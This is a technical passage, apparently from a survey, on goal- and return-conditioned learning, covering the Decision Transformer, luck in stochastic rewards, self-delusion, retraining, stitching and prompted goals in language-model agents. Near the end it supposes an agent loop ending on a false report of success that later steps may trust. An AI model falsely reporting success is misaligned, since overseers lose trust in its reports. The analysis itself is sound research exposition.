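The table compares the best results on three games, each with a maximum average of 1. In Connect Four, the opponent has a 20% chance of failing to place a piece in the rightmost column. One of the logged policies always plays there, so some of its wins are luck. In a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048, the only reward is for creating a 128 tile.

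| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 or 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Paster and colleagues give the Decision Transformer's Connect Four result as 0.8 in their results table but as no more than 0.2 in their text. ESPER scored higher than either figure. The Decision Transformer did no better with 5 million recorded steps than with a twentieth as many, as one would expect if the problem is the labels rather than the amount of data.

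ESPER depends on a rival network that predicts the environment well, and training two networks against each other can be unstable. In *Dichotomy of Control*, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) also argue that ESPER does not allow for randomness in the rewards, and that it gives two very different behaviours the same label if their average return is the same, so the policy may blend them.

Their own method does not use a return as the command. One network compresses the next 20 steps of an episode into a summary *z*, and the policy learns to predict actions from *z* and the history. A constraint removes luck from the summary:

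$$\mathrm{MI}(r_t; z \mid \text{history}, s_t, a_t) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{MI}(s_{t+1}; z \mid \text{history}, s_t, a_t) = 0$$

MI stands for *mutual information*, which is zero when knowing one quantity reveals nothing about the other. The summary may therefore describe what the agent will do, but not how the environment will respond. At run time, the program draws many summaries, uses a value network to predict the return of each, and gives the policy the one with the highest predicted return.

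If the constraint holds exactly, the networks fit perfectly, and the log reflects the real environment, the policy's average return equals the prediction. Yang and colleagues tested this on the problem of the good and bad machines. Return-conditioning chose the two machines equally often, no matter how rarely the good one appeared in the log, while their method came close to the best possible average. They also tested a slippery grid, where a move may take the agent sideways. When 30% of the logged actions were random, their method and the Decision Transformer performed similarly. At 70%, the Decision Transformer was barely better than plain imitation, while their method still learned reasonable policies. On simulated robots with added noise, their method generally beat the Decision Transformer, particularly on harder tasks.

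The guarantee covers only whether the policy achieves what the value network predicts, and a better policy may exist. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot do stitching. Both remedies also have to be applied during training, so a user with a Decision Transformer trained on raw returns can choose a safer target but cannot remove the effect of luck on what the model has learned.

### Actions mistaken for evidence

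Another kind of error appears only when a predictor starts to act. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with an expert stock trader who has private information about whether a stock will rise or fall. The trader buys before a rise, sells before a fall, and always makes a profit. The log contains the trades and the profits but not the private information.

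Suppose rises and falls are equally common. A perfect predictor trained on this log gives buying a probability of one half and predicts a profit with certainty after either trade. Both predictions are correct for the expert. If the predictor does the trading, it buys or sells at random and makes a profit only half the time, but it still predicts a profit with certainty.

The predictor has learned that a purchase is evidence of a coming rise, which is true only when someone who knows about the rise does the buying. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this error *self-delusion* and express it with two formulas, in which *θ* is the hidden direction of the stock:

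$$P(\text{profit} \mid \text{buy}) = \sum_\theta P(\text{profit} \mid \theta, \text{buy})\,P(\theta \mid \text{buy}) = 1$$

$$P(\text{profit} \mid do(\text{buy})) = \sum_\theta P(\text{profit} \mid \theta, \text{buy})\,P(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The symbol *do* marks an *intervention*, an action chosen independently of the hidden cause. An intervention does not change the probabilities of a rise and a fall.

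The delusion does most damage when further decisions depend on it. Suppose the expert is right 90% of the time, and the model has just bought at random. A news report that is right three times out of four now points to a fall, so the true probability of a rise is 25%. If the model counts its own purchase as if the expert had made it, it arrives at

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.25}{0.9 \times 0.25 + 0.1 \times 0.75} = 75\%$$

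and will probably keep a stock that it should sell.

Ortega and colleagues conclude that an agent should treat what it receives from the environment as evidence and its own actions as interventions. They show that such an agent converges to the expert's behaviour under broad conditions. However, computing the effect of an intervention requires knowing which hidden causes influenced the expert, and these may not be clear from a log of actions and observations. If the log contains everything the expert saw, treating actions as evidence gives the same result as treating them as interventions.

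They also apply the argument to the command. Choosing a goal is an action, so it provides no information about hidden facts, but a goal-conditioned model treats it as evidence about them. A user who asks the gambling agent for a return of 1 is in effect telling it that the next gamble will win. This makes the luck problem a form of self-delusion.

In language models, the actions are words. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that lacks information about who wrote a research paper and outputs "Maxwell". That name becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next words. In its training data, people who named an author usually knew the name, so the model may continue as if "Maxwell" were correct. Their experiments involve only small games, so they do not show how much of the false information from large language models arises this way.

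### Expecting later moves to be as poor as those in the data

A predictor can also mispredict its own future behaviour. Douglas and colleagues call this *predictor-policy incoherence* and demonstrate it with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. The best plan is to play three diamonds, which wins for certain. If the first card is a heart, the player wins with probability one half, whatever follows. Any other sequence loses.

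Suppose the log comes from players who chose at random. After a first diamond, they won only if the next two cards were also diamonds, which happened a quarter of the time. After a first heart, they won half the time. Conditioning on a win therefore gives

$$P(\text{diamond} \mid \text{win}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.25}{0.5 \times 0.25 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The model avoids the better card in two games out of three. But once it has played a diamond, it always plays the other two, because nobody in the log won any other way from there. Its first choice therefore allows for later mistakes that it will never make. The robot at the two doors undervalued the room with the ten buttons for the same reason.

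The remedy is to let the model play, keep the games it wins, and train it on those. When the model plays, starting with a diamond always leads to a win and starting with a heart still leads to one half the time, so each round of retraining doubles the odds of starting with a diamond.

| Policy | Chance of a diamond first | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Random players in the log | 1/2 | 37.5% |
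| Conditioned on a win | 1/3 | 66.7% |
| Retrained once | 1/2 | 75.0% |
| Retrained twice | 2/3 | 83.3% |
| Retrained three times | 4/5 | 90.0% |

Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges to an optimal policy if the initial policy gives every action a nonzero probability. The proof assumes exact training, a finite game and a win-or-lose reward at the end. The proof works backwards from the last move, because each choice improves once the moves after it are good.

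Retraining also corrects self-delusion. When the model's own trades enter the log, buying no longer predicts a rise, and a network trained on the new data learns that either trade makes a profit half the time. Retraining requires running the model in the real environment and recording what happens, but not identifying the hidden cause.

### Experiments with retraining

Douglas and colleagues tested both effects with small Decision Transformer-style models. To study self-delusion, they used a padlock with 15 switches. Ten settings of the code were the same in every episode and five varied, and the experts in the log always knew the whole code. In a smaller version with three unknown switches, flipping each one in turn tries only four of the eight combinations, so the lock should open half the time. The model predicted a nearly 100% chance of success.

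They then trained the model on its own attempts, with the unsuccessful ones marked as failures. This made its predictions more accurate. On the full padlock, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and the true chance of success fell from 1.39 to 0.18. But the share of padlocks opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, because retraining could not supply the missing part of the code. The expert data were still valuable, since a network trained only on random play opened 0.05% of the padlocks.

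The other experiment used tic-tac-toe against an opponent that moved at random. The model first learned from all 255,168 possible games. It then played 10,000 games with the command to win, trained on them, and repeated the process. A win scored 1 and a draw 0.5.

| Model, asked to win | Score when moving first | Score when moving second |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After one round | 0.82 | 0.68 |
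| After two rounds | 0.83 | 0.68 |

The model moved first in all the retraining games, so some of the improvement carried over to positions it had not practised. It is less clear whether the model became more coherent. Douglas and colleagues measured incoherence by how much the request for a win changed the model's predictions. In games where the model moved first, this measure was slightly higher after two rounds than at the start, though their theorem predicts a decline only in the limit of many rounds. Practice improved the model's scores, but it may not have done so by removing this error.

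Both experiments correct the errors by changing the model's weights, which cannot be done with a fixed model. A user can give a fixed model a new command, but its predictions about the consequences of its actions and about its own later actions still come from its last training. Many language models are trained further on their own outputs before release, and Douglas and colleagues suggest that correcting such errors may be one reason this training makes them more capable.

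A user can change how much of its own history the model receives. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) studied language models on long sequences of simple steps and found that earlier mistakes in the input made further mistakes more likely. Asking the models to check their work did not fully solve this, but removing older turns from the input improved performance considerably. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that the same research found that earlier mistakes had this effect regardless of model size, but not when the models reasoned at length before answering. One possible explanation is that a history full of mistakes suggests a careless writer, and the model predicts what such a writer would do next. A user can remove old turns only when later steps do not depend on them.

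### Repeated training on relabelled data

Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022) showed in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* that upside-down reinforcement learning has no guarantee of reaching the best policy in random environments, even though it trains on its own play.

Hindsight relabelling causes this problem, as the good and bad machines show. Suppose an agent starts by choosing at random, and its user commands returns of 1 and 0 equally often. After one round of training, the agent chooses the good machine 90% of the time when the command is 1, and the bad machine 90% of the time when the command is 0. Across both commands, it still uses each machine half the time. Relabelling ignores which command the agent was following, so further rounds of training produce the same policy. When the command is 1, the agent gets 1 in 82%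 of tries, although it could get 1 in 90% by always choosing the good machine.

Suppose the agent learns each command only from episodes in which the user gave that command and the agent fulfilled it. The odds of choosing the good machine when asked for 1 then multiply by nine in every round, so the probability of choosing it rises from 90% to 98.8% to 99.9%. Douglas and colleagues apply the same update to the card game. It is also an older method called *reward-weighted regression*. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, proved that this method reaches the best policy when the policy is represented exactly. Its drawback is that the agent discards every episode that achieved something other than its command, and relabelling was meant to make use of those episodes.

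*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025) examines how the practical algorithms relate to these two cases. The version by Srivastava and colleagues keeps only its best episodes in a buffer and bases new commands on them. If returns can only be 0 or 1, and every training example runs to the end of its episode, the buffer fills up with episodes in which the agent was asked for 1 and got it, and the algorithm becomes reward-weighted regression. In environments where high returns are rare even with the best actions, and failed attempts at them end badly, an agent that follows the same rule may keep trying for high returns and get less than one that aims for a moderate return.

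The paper proves that the agent behaves optimally in environments without randomness, and its main results extend this proof to environments with a little randomness. In these environments, the agent's chance of fulfilling its commands is close to the best possible after any finite number of rounds, whereas the theorem of Brandfonbrener and colleagues covers only one round. The results also suggest that the first round is about as effective as any later one in this respect.

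"Optimal" here means fulfilling the command, not earning a high return. With the gamble that pays 1 once in a million tries, an agent that always gambles when asked for 1 counts as optimal, because no other policy gets exactly 1 more often. But it earns almost nothing when it could have earned 0.9. The stability results therefore do not guarantee a high return when the user gives an unwise command.

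The algorithm can be unstable in environments with more randomness. The paper constructs cases in which an arbitrarily small change in the environment's probabilities causes a large jump in how often the trained agent fulfils its commands. Training in a slightly inaccurate simulator could therefore produce a very different policy than training in the real environment would.

For an unlimited number of rounds, the paper proves in two special cases that the policy is near-optimal when the environment is nearly deterministic. Either the agent starts often enough in every combination of situation and command that matters, or each of those combinations has only one best action. The general case is still open, but the result holds if every round mixes some random actions into the policy. The *Online Decision Transformer*, a version that continues training on its own episodes, does something similar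 by rewarding varied actions. Random actions also limit how often the agent can choose the best one. If one of four actions is best and a tenth of the policy is random, the limit is 92.5%. Less random mixing raises this limit, but the guarantee then requires an environment even closer to deterministic. All these proofs assume a finite environment, unlimited data and a policy that fits the data exactly.

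## Scores and goals outside the training data

A request can fall outside the training data in three ways. A user might ask the nine-square robot for a return of 14 from its starting corner, where no episode has earned more than 7. The user might ask it to go from that corner to the coffee when some episodes start in the corner and others end at the coffee, but none does both. Or the user might send it to the battery when no recorded episode reached the battery's corner. Researchers call all three kinds of request "unseen", but a model can handle one kind and fail at another.

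### Returns above the best in the log

The Bayes formula for the conditioned policy divides by *P*(*g* | *s*), the probability of the requested outcome from the current situation. For a return of 14, both this probability and the numerator are 0, so the formula is undefined. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that the training objective does not determine the move either. Two networks can fit the whole log equally well and still choose different moves when given a return of 14. The move then depends on how the network generalises from lower returns.

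Requesting a higher return than any in the training data sometimes works. Chen and colleagues did this on the Atari game Seaquest and concluded that the Decision Transformer is "sometimes capable of extrapolation". However, the training data came from weak play, and even the model's own score was far below a professional gamer's.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, give examples of both success and failure. They used RvS, the simpler return-conditioned network that Emmons and colleagues introduced, and gave it three target returns for each log, set at 70%, 90% and 110% of the way from a random policy's return to an expert's. The table shows the scores for some of the logs.

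| Robot and log | Target 70% | Target 90% | Target 110% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, one mediocre policy | 43.1 | 36.8 | 25.5 |
| HalfCheetah, an agent's training history | 15.2 | 9.6 | 5.2 |
| Hopper, one mediocre policy | 52.1 | 47.9 | 38.5 |
| Hopper, mediocre and expert behaviour | 65.0 | 96.2 | 106.5 |
| Walker, mediocre and expert behaviour | 65.1 | 69.2 | 106.2 |

A higher target score improves the robot's performance when the log includes expert episodes, but worsens it when the log has none. Walker was an exception, since its score hardly changed with the target on the log from a mediocre policy.

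A return can also occur in the log but be too rare to learn from. In *Rebalancing Return Coverage for Conditional Sequence Modeling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Chen and colleagues extend the coverage bound of Brandfonbrener and colleagues to this case. The possible shortfall grows if the log rarely contains either the best achievable return or the returns that the program may request at run time. They therefore give the best episodes more weight in training, though this cannot help with a return that no episode achieved. Simply duplicating the best episodes raised the Decision Transformer's average score on three simulated robots from 100.6 to 103.7, and their own method raised it to 104.0.

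A higher return may even require an action that is absent from the training data. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) calls the ability to find such an action *state-level extrapolation*, and reports a small single-state experiment in which the Decision Transformer had little of it. This is unsurprising, because the model learns by imitating recorded actions.

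### A log of ten billion episodes

Some returns are possible under the behaviour policy but so unlikely that no realistic log will contain them. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct such a case with four states and no randomness in the environment, which can be pictured as a robot choosing between two rooms. An episode lasts *H* steps, and on the first step the behaviour policy sends the robot into the left or right room with equal probability. Each button press gives a reward of 1 in the left room and 0.5 in the right. At every later step, the policy presses the button with probability 0.1 on the left and 0.5 on the right. If it does anything else, the robot leaves the room and receives no more reward.

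The best plan is to go left and keep pressing. With *H* = 20, this earns 19, while the right room offers at most 9.5. To earn a return of *k*, the robot needs *k* presses in a row on the left or 2*k* on the right, so the probabilities are roughly

$$P(k \mid \text{left}) \approx 0.1^k \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(k \mid \text{right}) \approx 0.5^{2k} = 0.25^k$$

For a return of 3, that is about 1 in 1,000 on the left and 1 in 64 on the right, so a user who requests 3 will usually send the robot to the worse room. Only returns of *H*/2 or more are out of reach on the right. On the left they take at least *H*/2 presses in a row, which happens with a probability of at most 10<sup>−*H*/2</sup>. The log therefore needs on the order of 10<sup>*H*/2</sup> episodes before it is likely to contain one, or ten billion for an episode of 20 steps. (A request for 0 also favours the left room, because most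 recorded visits there earned nothing, but the robot then leaves without pressing the button.)

Extrapolating from a smaller log would not help either. Higher recorded returns are more strongly associated with the right-hand room, so a network that extends this pattern to a return of 19 will also go right.

Dynamic programming avoids the problem because it needs examples of each move but not of the whole sequence. The robot presses the left button in one episode in twenty, so a hundred episodes will almost certainly include some presses. Each shows that pressing the button gives a reward of 1 and leaves the robot in the room. The last press is therefore worth 1, the last two are worth 2, and so on back to the entrance, where "left" is worth 19 and "right" 9.5, even though no episode contains 19 presses in a row.

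Brandfonbrener and colleagues found a similar effect with neural networks. They recorded random walks of a simulated point on a plane with a goal region in the centre, and labelled the same kind of data with different reward functions. When the reward rose gradually towards the goal, return-conditioned models did well, though not as well as Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), a dynamic-programming method for recorded data. They then put a ring with a reward of −1 around the goal. Most walks that reached the goal now lost more in the ring than they gained in the goal region, and the return-conditioned models never learned to earn a positive return. The walks contained the same information about how the point moves, but the useful ones could no longer be identified by their returns.

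### Requesting only what the data support

One safeguard is to choose the target from the data. The usual countdown subtracts each reward from the target. Liu and colleagues instead estimate, at every step, the highest return-to-go that any recorded episode achieved from the current state, and request that. Suppose a user asks the nine-square robot for a return of 6, and its first move is up, for a reward of −1. The countdown would then request 7, which the robot could meet only by wasting a move. If some recorded episode earned 8 from that square, the new rule would request 8. Chen and colleagues used a similar idea in their shortest-path demonstration.

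Liu and colleagues prove that this rule does at least as well as any countdown that starts from a recorded return. It can also beat every episode in the log. In one example, three recorded episodes earned 80, 81 and 75. A countdown can at best reproduce the 81, but under the new rule the model takes the first action of that episode and then switches to another episode with a better ending. This advantage depends on repeatable outcomes. In the earlier choice between a safe action and a gamble, the highest return on record comes from luck, so the rule would make the model gamble every time.

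Liu and colleagues recommend estimating the highest return with *quantile regression*, which finds a return that, say, 99% of the recorded continuations do not exceed. The more common *expectile regression* computes an average weighted toward high returns, which may be a return that no episode achieved. If every recorded return is 0 or 1, for example, the estimate might be 0.9. On nine D4RL logs, RvS averaged 66.9 with the quantile version of the rule and 58.2 with the best of the three fixed targets. The Decision Transformer gained less, rising from 74.7 to 76.4.

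The rule had almost no effect on the harder AntMaze tasks, where a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze and earns a reward only at the goal. On the medium-sized mazes, RvS scored below 1 out of 100 with or without the rule. If no recorded episode leads from the robot's position to the goal, the highest recorded return from that position is 0, and the robot cannot work out which way to go from a request for 0. Liu and colleagues prove that a version of the rule that looks ahead over several joined segments can find the best policy the data support, though this version performs much of the same computation as dynamic programming.

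### Two routes that cross

The same difficulty arises when the command is a place. Picture a plus-shaped corridor with five squares:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| | North | |
| West | Centre | East |
| | South | |

One group of robots always travels from West through Centre to East, and another from South through Centre to North. Hindsight relabelling turns their episodes into six kinds of training example.

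| Current square | Goal | Recorded move |
|---|---|---|
| West | Centre | Right |
| West | East | Right |
| Centre | East | Right |
| South | Centre | Up |
| South | North | Up |
| Centre | North | Up |

Now a user asks a robot at South to go to East. The log includes moves from South to Centre and from Centre to East, but no example has South as the current square and East as the goal. Two simple rules fit the examples equally well. One is to go up from South whatever the goal, which happens to be correct. The other is to go right whenever the goal is East, which sends the robot into the wall.

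Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, trained ten Decision Transformers on a map like this, with places instead of returns as commands. Three reached the goal. Those three had learned to ignore the goal when in the starting square, and the other seven had learned to ignore the square when given this goal. The team then changed the log so that the correct move from the starting square depended on the goal, and all ten models failed. On a slightly larger map, all ten succeeded at first, but none did after a similar change. The early successes were therefore due to coincidences in the data, and the models had not learned to combine the two routes.

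Brandfonbrener and colleagues had seen something similar with return-conditioned models. They put a wall into the point-mass environment and recorded some episodes that went upwards from the start without reaching the goal, and others that went from the left side to the goal. RvS combined them into a route from the start to the goal almost as well as dynamic programming did. The Decision Transformer failed completely because it also receives the history of the episode, and every recorded episode with that beginning had continued to the top. RvS failed too when they added episodes that went to the right from the start, because its earlier success had come from following the most common direction in the data.

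*Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) describes a deterministic environment in which the Decision Transformer cannot be relied on to act optimally, even though the data include every action in every state. The argument assumes that, for an unfamiliar history, the model blends the actions it learned for recorded histories that end in the same state.

### Why more data of the same kind may not help

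In the corridor, even an infinite log contains no trip from South to East, because each group keeps to its own route. Ghugare and colleagues use a similar map to explain why large datasets may not produce stitching. Supervised learning has guarantees for new examples from the training distribution, but a trip from South to East comes from a different one. They call the ability to handle such unseen pairs of start and goal *combinatorial generalisation*.

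The difference is easy to overlook because it doesn't show up in counts of visits to single squares. A robot that imitates the whole log without a goal goes up from Centre half the time and right the other half, and it visits each square as often as the recorded robots did. But half of its trips from South end at East, where no recorded trip from South ended.

Ghugare and colleagues also found that existing tests of stitching were too easy. In the D4RL mazes, most of the tested pairs of starts and goals already occurred together in the logs. They recorded new data in mazes of three sizes, for a rolling ball and for a four-legged robot. Each data-collecting policy moved around its own region, with a small overlap between regions, and the researchers tested trips from one region to another. The Decision Transformer and RvS both performed poorly. In the ball mazes, ten times as much data (10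 million transitions) barely improved the Decision Transformer, and adding layers made no difference.

Their remedy is to create the missing training examples:

1. Sort all the recorded states into clusters of states that are close together.
2. For about half of the training examples, pick a random state from the same cluster as the goal. It may come from a different episode.
3. Replace the goal with a state that came later in that episode.

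In the corridor, the example "from South to Centre, go up" can become "from South to East, go up", because another robot passed through Centre on its way to East. Changing goals in this way improved both networks on five of the six mazes. Across ten environments, including some with camera images, it improved performance by up to 2.5 times.

One of these environments combined two kinds of unseen request. In the log, one policy had collected the first of two keys and another had collected the second, and each key was worth 1. At test time the user asked for a return of 2, which was higher than any episode had earned. The new examples helped RvS here as well.

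The method needs a way to tell which states are close, but two points on opposite sides of a thin wall can be near each other even though a robot cannot go straight from one to the other. *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (Lei, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) found that a Decision Transformer trained on such examples often steered through walls in a medium-sized maze. The paper attributes this to unsuitable goals.

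### Whether stitching requires dynamic programming

The standard view is that dynamic programming provides stitching and supervised learning does not. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, using agents that carry boxes to target positions on a grid. Each agent has a *critic*, a network that scores the available actions for a given goal. Some critics learned by dynamic programming, from the estimated value of the next state. Others used *Monte Carlo* learning, which relies only on what happened later in the same episode.

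In the first test, the agents trained on moving boxes from one quarter of a six-by-six board to an adjacent quarter, then had to move them to the diagonally opposite one. With one box, a dynamic-programming critic was almost perfect, while the Monte Carlo critics did much worse on the diagonal task than on the training task. With four boxes, even the dynamic-programming critic never succeeded on the diagonal task. One reason is that an agent may carry one box to the far quarter before bringing the others halfway, which creates an arrangement that never occurred in training.

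In the second test, the agent had to move three boxes, whereas in training one of the three was already in place. Here the agents could succeed without leaving familiar arrangements. Four of the five methods, including two that used Monte Carlo learning, did nearly as well as in training. A much larger critic narrowed the remaining gap, and network size mattered more than the choice between the two ways of learning.

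Dynamic programming is therefore neither always necessary nor always sufficient. These results do not contradict Ghugare and colleagues' finding that extra layers did not help. Bortkiewicz and colleagues studied critics that compare actions, and their agents collected 500 million transitions for themselves, whereas a Decision Transformer imitates recorded actions from a fixed log. The grid was also very simple. It remains open whether a larger imitator would learn to stitch if the log were rich enough.

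Lei and colleagues tried to add stitching to conditioned imitation without dynamic programming. Their policy receives the goal and the estimated probability of reaching it after the action. One network estimates this probability from the log. At run time, the model predicts the highest probability that the data support, then chooses an action to match it. For the trip from South to East, going up should have a probability of one half and going right a probability of zero, so the policy chooses "up" when given one half.

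The one half is correct if robots choose a direction afresh at Centre. But the log contains no robot that started at South and ended at East, so a perfect estimator fitted to whole episodes would give 0 for both moves. The method must therefore benefit from how its networks generalise between similar states and goals.

The method beat the original versions of both networks on all of Ghugare and colleagues' ball mazes, and it also did better there than adding new goals. The team then adapted it to returns and tested it on six AntMaze logs from D4RL. The Decision Transformer averaged 21, the new method 53, CQL 62 and IQL 72. On the two largest mazes, the Decision Transformer scored 0 on both, while the new method scored 38 and 30. These figures are the best scores reached during training, so they may somewhat overstate performance.

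Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, put dynamic programming into the preparation of the training data. A *geometric horizon model* takes a state and an action and generates a state that might occur later. Its predictions *M* satisfy

$$M(\cdot \mid s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,P(\cdot \mid s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[M(\cdot \mid s',a')\right]$$

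Here *P* gives the probabilities of the next state *s′*, and *a′* is a move that the mixture of recorded policies might make there. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, determines how far ahead the model looks. With *γ* = 0.998, as in the ball mazes, the average is 500 steps. In the corridor, the prediction for South draws on the prediction for Centre, which includes East, so the model can generate East as a future of South. (The actual training takes *a′* from the log, so it joins episodes where they share both a state and a move.)

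Half of the policy's training examples then use generated states as goals, and the policy learns from them by ordinary imitation. The table shows the average success rate on tasks that require stitching.

| Tasks | Recorded goals only | With generated goals |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in four mazes | 31% | 79% |
| Four-legged robot in two mazes, from images | 29% | 56% |
| Moving cubes and pressing buttons | 13% | 52% |

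In the largest ball maze, success rose from 0% to 54%, although the recorded trips covered at most four cells. Two comparisons suggest that the gain came from joining episodes. Average success in the ball mazes was 37% when the generator learned only from futures within single episodes, and 50% with the clustering method of Ghugare and colleagues, which joins only two episodes at a time. On the image-based mazes, however, a hierarchical method that learns values reached 69%, better than the method of Lawson and colleagues.

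Lawson and colleagues prove that with a perfect generator and no recorded goals, their method amounts to a single step of improvement on the behaviour policy. Each move is weighted by how likely the recorded behaviour is to reach the goal afterwards. The two-door example showed why this can fall short of the best policy. The method also does not allow a fixed model to make new connections, because the policy has to train on the generated goals before anyone requests them.

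### Goals that no episode reached

If the battery's corner never appears in the log, joining episodes cannot produce an example of going there. The network has to respond to a goal it has never received, and its response depends heavily on how the command represents that goal. If the command gives the row and column of a square, a robot that has learned to go right for goals further to the right, and down for goals further down, may well head for the battery's corner. If each square instead has its own on/off input, the one for the battery's corner was always off during training, so its weights were never learned and switching it on has an arbitrary effect.

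The model from Furuta and colleagues that followed requested speeds had the easier kind of command. The speeds the team left out of training also lay between speeds in the training data, so the model's success is weaker evidence about goals far outside that range.

In *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that when the training data are fixed, *weighted imitation*, which copies recorded actions but gives more weight to the better ones, generalises to new goals better than pessimistic value-based methods such as CQL. They developed a theory of which design choices matter and used it to build a method called GOAT. On a benchmark with 9 tasks like those in training and 17 that differed from them, GOAT beat the best existing methods by a large margin.

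This result reverses the usual ranking on the AntMaze tasks, where value-based methods did best. A plausible explanation is that an agent in a maze of familiar places can use the values of intermediate states to join known routes, but when the goal never occurred in the training data, every value is an extrapolation. An agent that picks the action with the highest value may then pick the one whose value is most overestimated. A network trained to imitate at least tends to choose an action that made sense for similar goals.

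Even good generalisation depends on the unseen place being like the places in the log. If there is a wall in front of the battery's corner and the log doesn't record it, a robot that correctly infers the direction will still walk into the wall.

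## How a prompt gives a language model a goal

The instruction "fetch the coffee, but if the way is blocked, come back" is too complicated to express as a return, a goal state or a recorded trajectory, but anyone can type it into a language model. An objective that a user gives a model in its input text, the *prompt*, is a *prompted goal*. Like a target return, it leaves the weights unchanged, but it has no separate input from the rest of the text. The model's response to it depends on what the model has learned about text.

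### From predicting text to taking actions

In *pretraining*, its first round of training, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of existing documents. Suppose the prompt begins a story in which Mira stands in the bottom-left corner of a nine-square room and badly needs the coffee in the top-right corner. Although pretraining never rewarded reaching the coffee, a good predictor will give a high probability to her moving up or right, because people in stories usually act to get what they want.

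The prompt is also evidence about who is writing. If *x* is the prompt, *y* is a continuation and *c* is a kind of author or character, a perfect predictor outputs

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, c)$$

Suppose a chess question looks like a post from a beginners' forum, where experts write 20% of the answers and are right 90% of the time, while novices write the rest and are right 30% of the time. The model then answers correctly with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 42%. If the prompt adds that a grandmaster is answering, and this raises the share of experts to 95%, the probability rises to 87%. The model's chess knowledge is the same in both cases. In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus describes a real case in which a user got a poor answer from an early GPT model, and a good one after asking how a super-smart AI would answer.

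A model with only this training is hard to direct. Given "Write a letter to my landlord about the heating", it may continue with more writing exercises, because the sentence could come from a textbook. So developers train it further on requests paired with suitable replies. They usually add *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare replies and training makes the preferred kind more likely. After this further training, the most likely continuation of a request is a reply that carries it out.

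The model still only produces text. To make it act, a program runs it in a loop:

1. The program gives the model the goal, a list of available tools and a record of everything that has happened so far.
2. The model writes either a request to use a tool, in an agreed format, or a final message.
3. If the model requested a tool, the program runs it, adds the request and the result to the record, and goes back to step 1.
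4. If the model wrote a final message, the program stops.

Suppose the robot on the nine-square grid gets the instruction about the coffee, its only tool moves it one square, and a box stands in the middle of the top row.

| Pass | The model's output | What the program adds to the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request to move up | The robot is in the middle of the left column |
| 2 | Request to move up | The robot is in the top-left corner |
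| 3 | Request to move right | A box blocks the way |
| 4 | Request to move down | The robot is in the middle of the left column |
| 5 | Request to move down | The robot is in the bottom-left corner |
| 6 | Message that the way was blocked and the robot has come back | Nothing; the loop ends |

From the middle of the left column, the robot moves up on the second pass and down on the fifth. The weights, the instruction and the square are the same; only the record differs. The program running a Decision Transformer would have updated the target after every move. Here the instruction stays as the user wrote it, so the model has to infer from the record which part now applies.

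The robot could also have walked around the box through the centre. If the user meant "come back if every way is blocked", the robot gave up too early, but the loop still ends.

### How a prompted goal differs from a return token

A return can only specify how much of one reward to get, while words can express conditions, exceptions and prohibitions. A prompt can include the command "stay away from the other dot", which the goal-conditioned policies in the chase could not take as input. Words also help with goals that nobody has demonstrated. "Fetch the battery" shares a verb with "fetch the coffee", so a model can build its response to a new request from familiar parts, which is impossible when each goal has its own on/off input. However, words are less exact. The sentence "the way is blocked" had two meanings, while a return of 7 has only one once the reward function is fixed.

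Hindsight relabelling ensures that every return in the training data is the one the episode went on to earn, but pretraining text doesn't guarantee that a stated goal is reached. Someone who announces a plan to run a marathon may drop out halfway, or never mention it again. A pretrained model therefore learns what people with a stated goal tend to do and write next, including how they fail.

Instruction training strengthens the connection between a request and success at it, but often only as far as people can judge success. If raters cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong but convincing one, training rewards both. Reinforcement learning on tasks with an automatic test, such as code that has to run correctly, links the request to real success. So does relabelling failed attempts, as Xu and colleagues and Ding do.

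With a return token, the environment supplies a reward after every step, and anyone can compare the total with the requested return at the end. The loop above has no reward. It ended because the model wrote a message without a tool request, and it would have ended even if that message had been false. Developers can add a check, such as running tests on the finished code or asking a second model to review the record. But for many requests, such as a letter that will persuade the landlord, no program could test the result in time. A false report of success in the middle of a task also stays in the record, where the model may treat it as evidence, just as the predictors wrongly treated their own trades as information.

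### A predictor with no side of its own

The same pretrained model can continue the moves of a chess player who wants to win or of a parent who is letting a child win. In *Simulators*, janus generalises this into the *prediction orthogonality thesis*: a model trained only to predict can simulate agents with any objective, at any level of skill up to the limit of the model's own capability. Unlike Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, it concerns a single trained network that can act for many different goals, so it is directly relevant to whether a user can change the goal of a fixed model.

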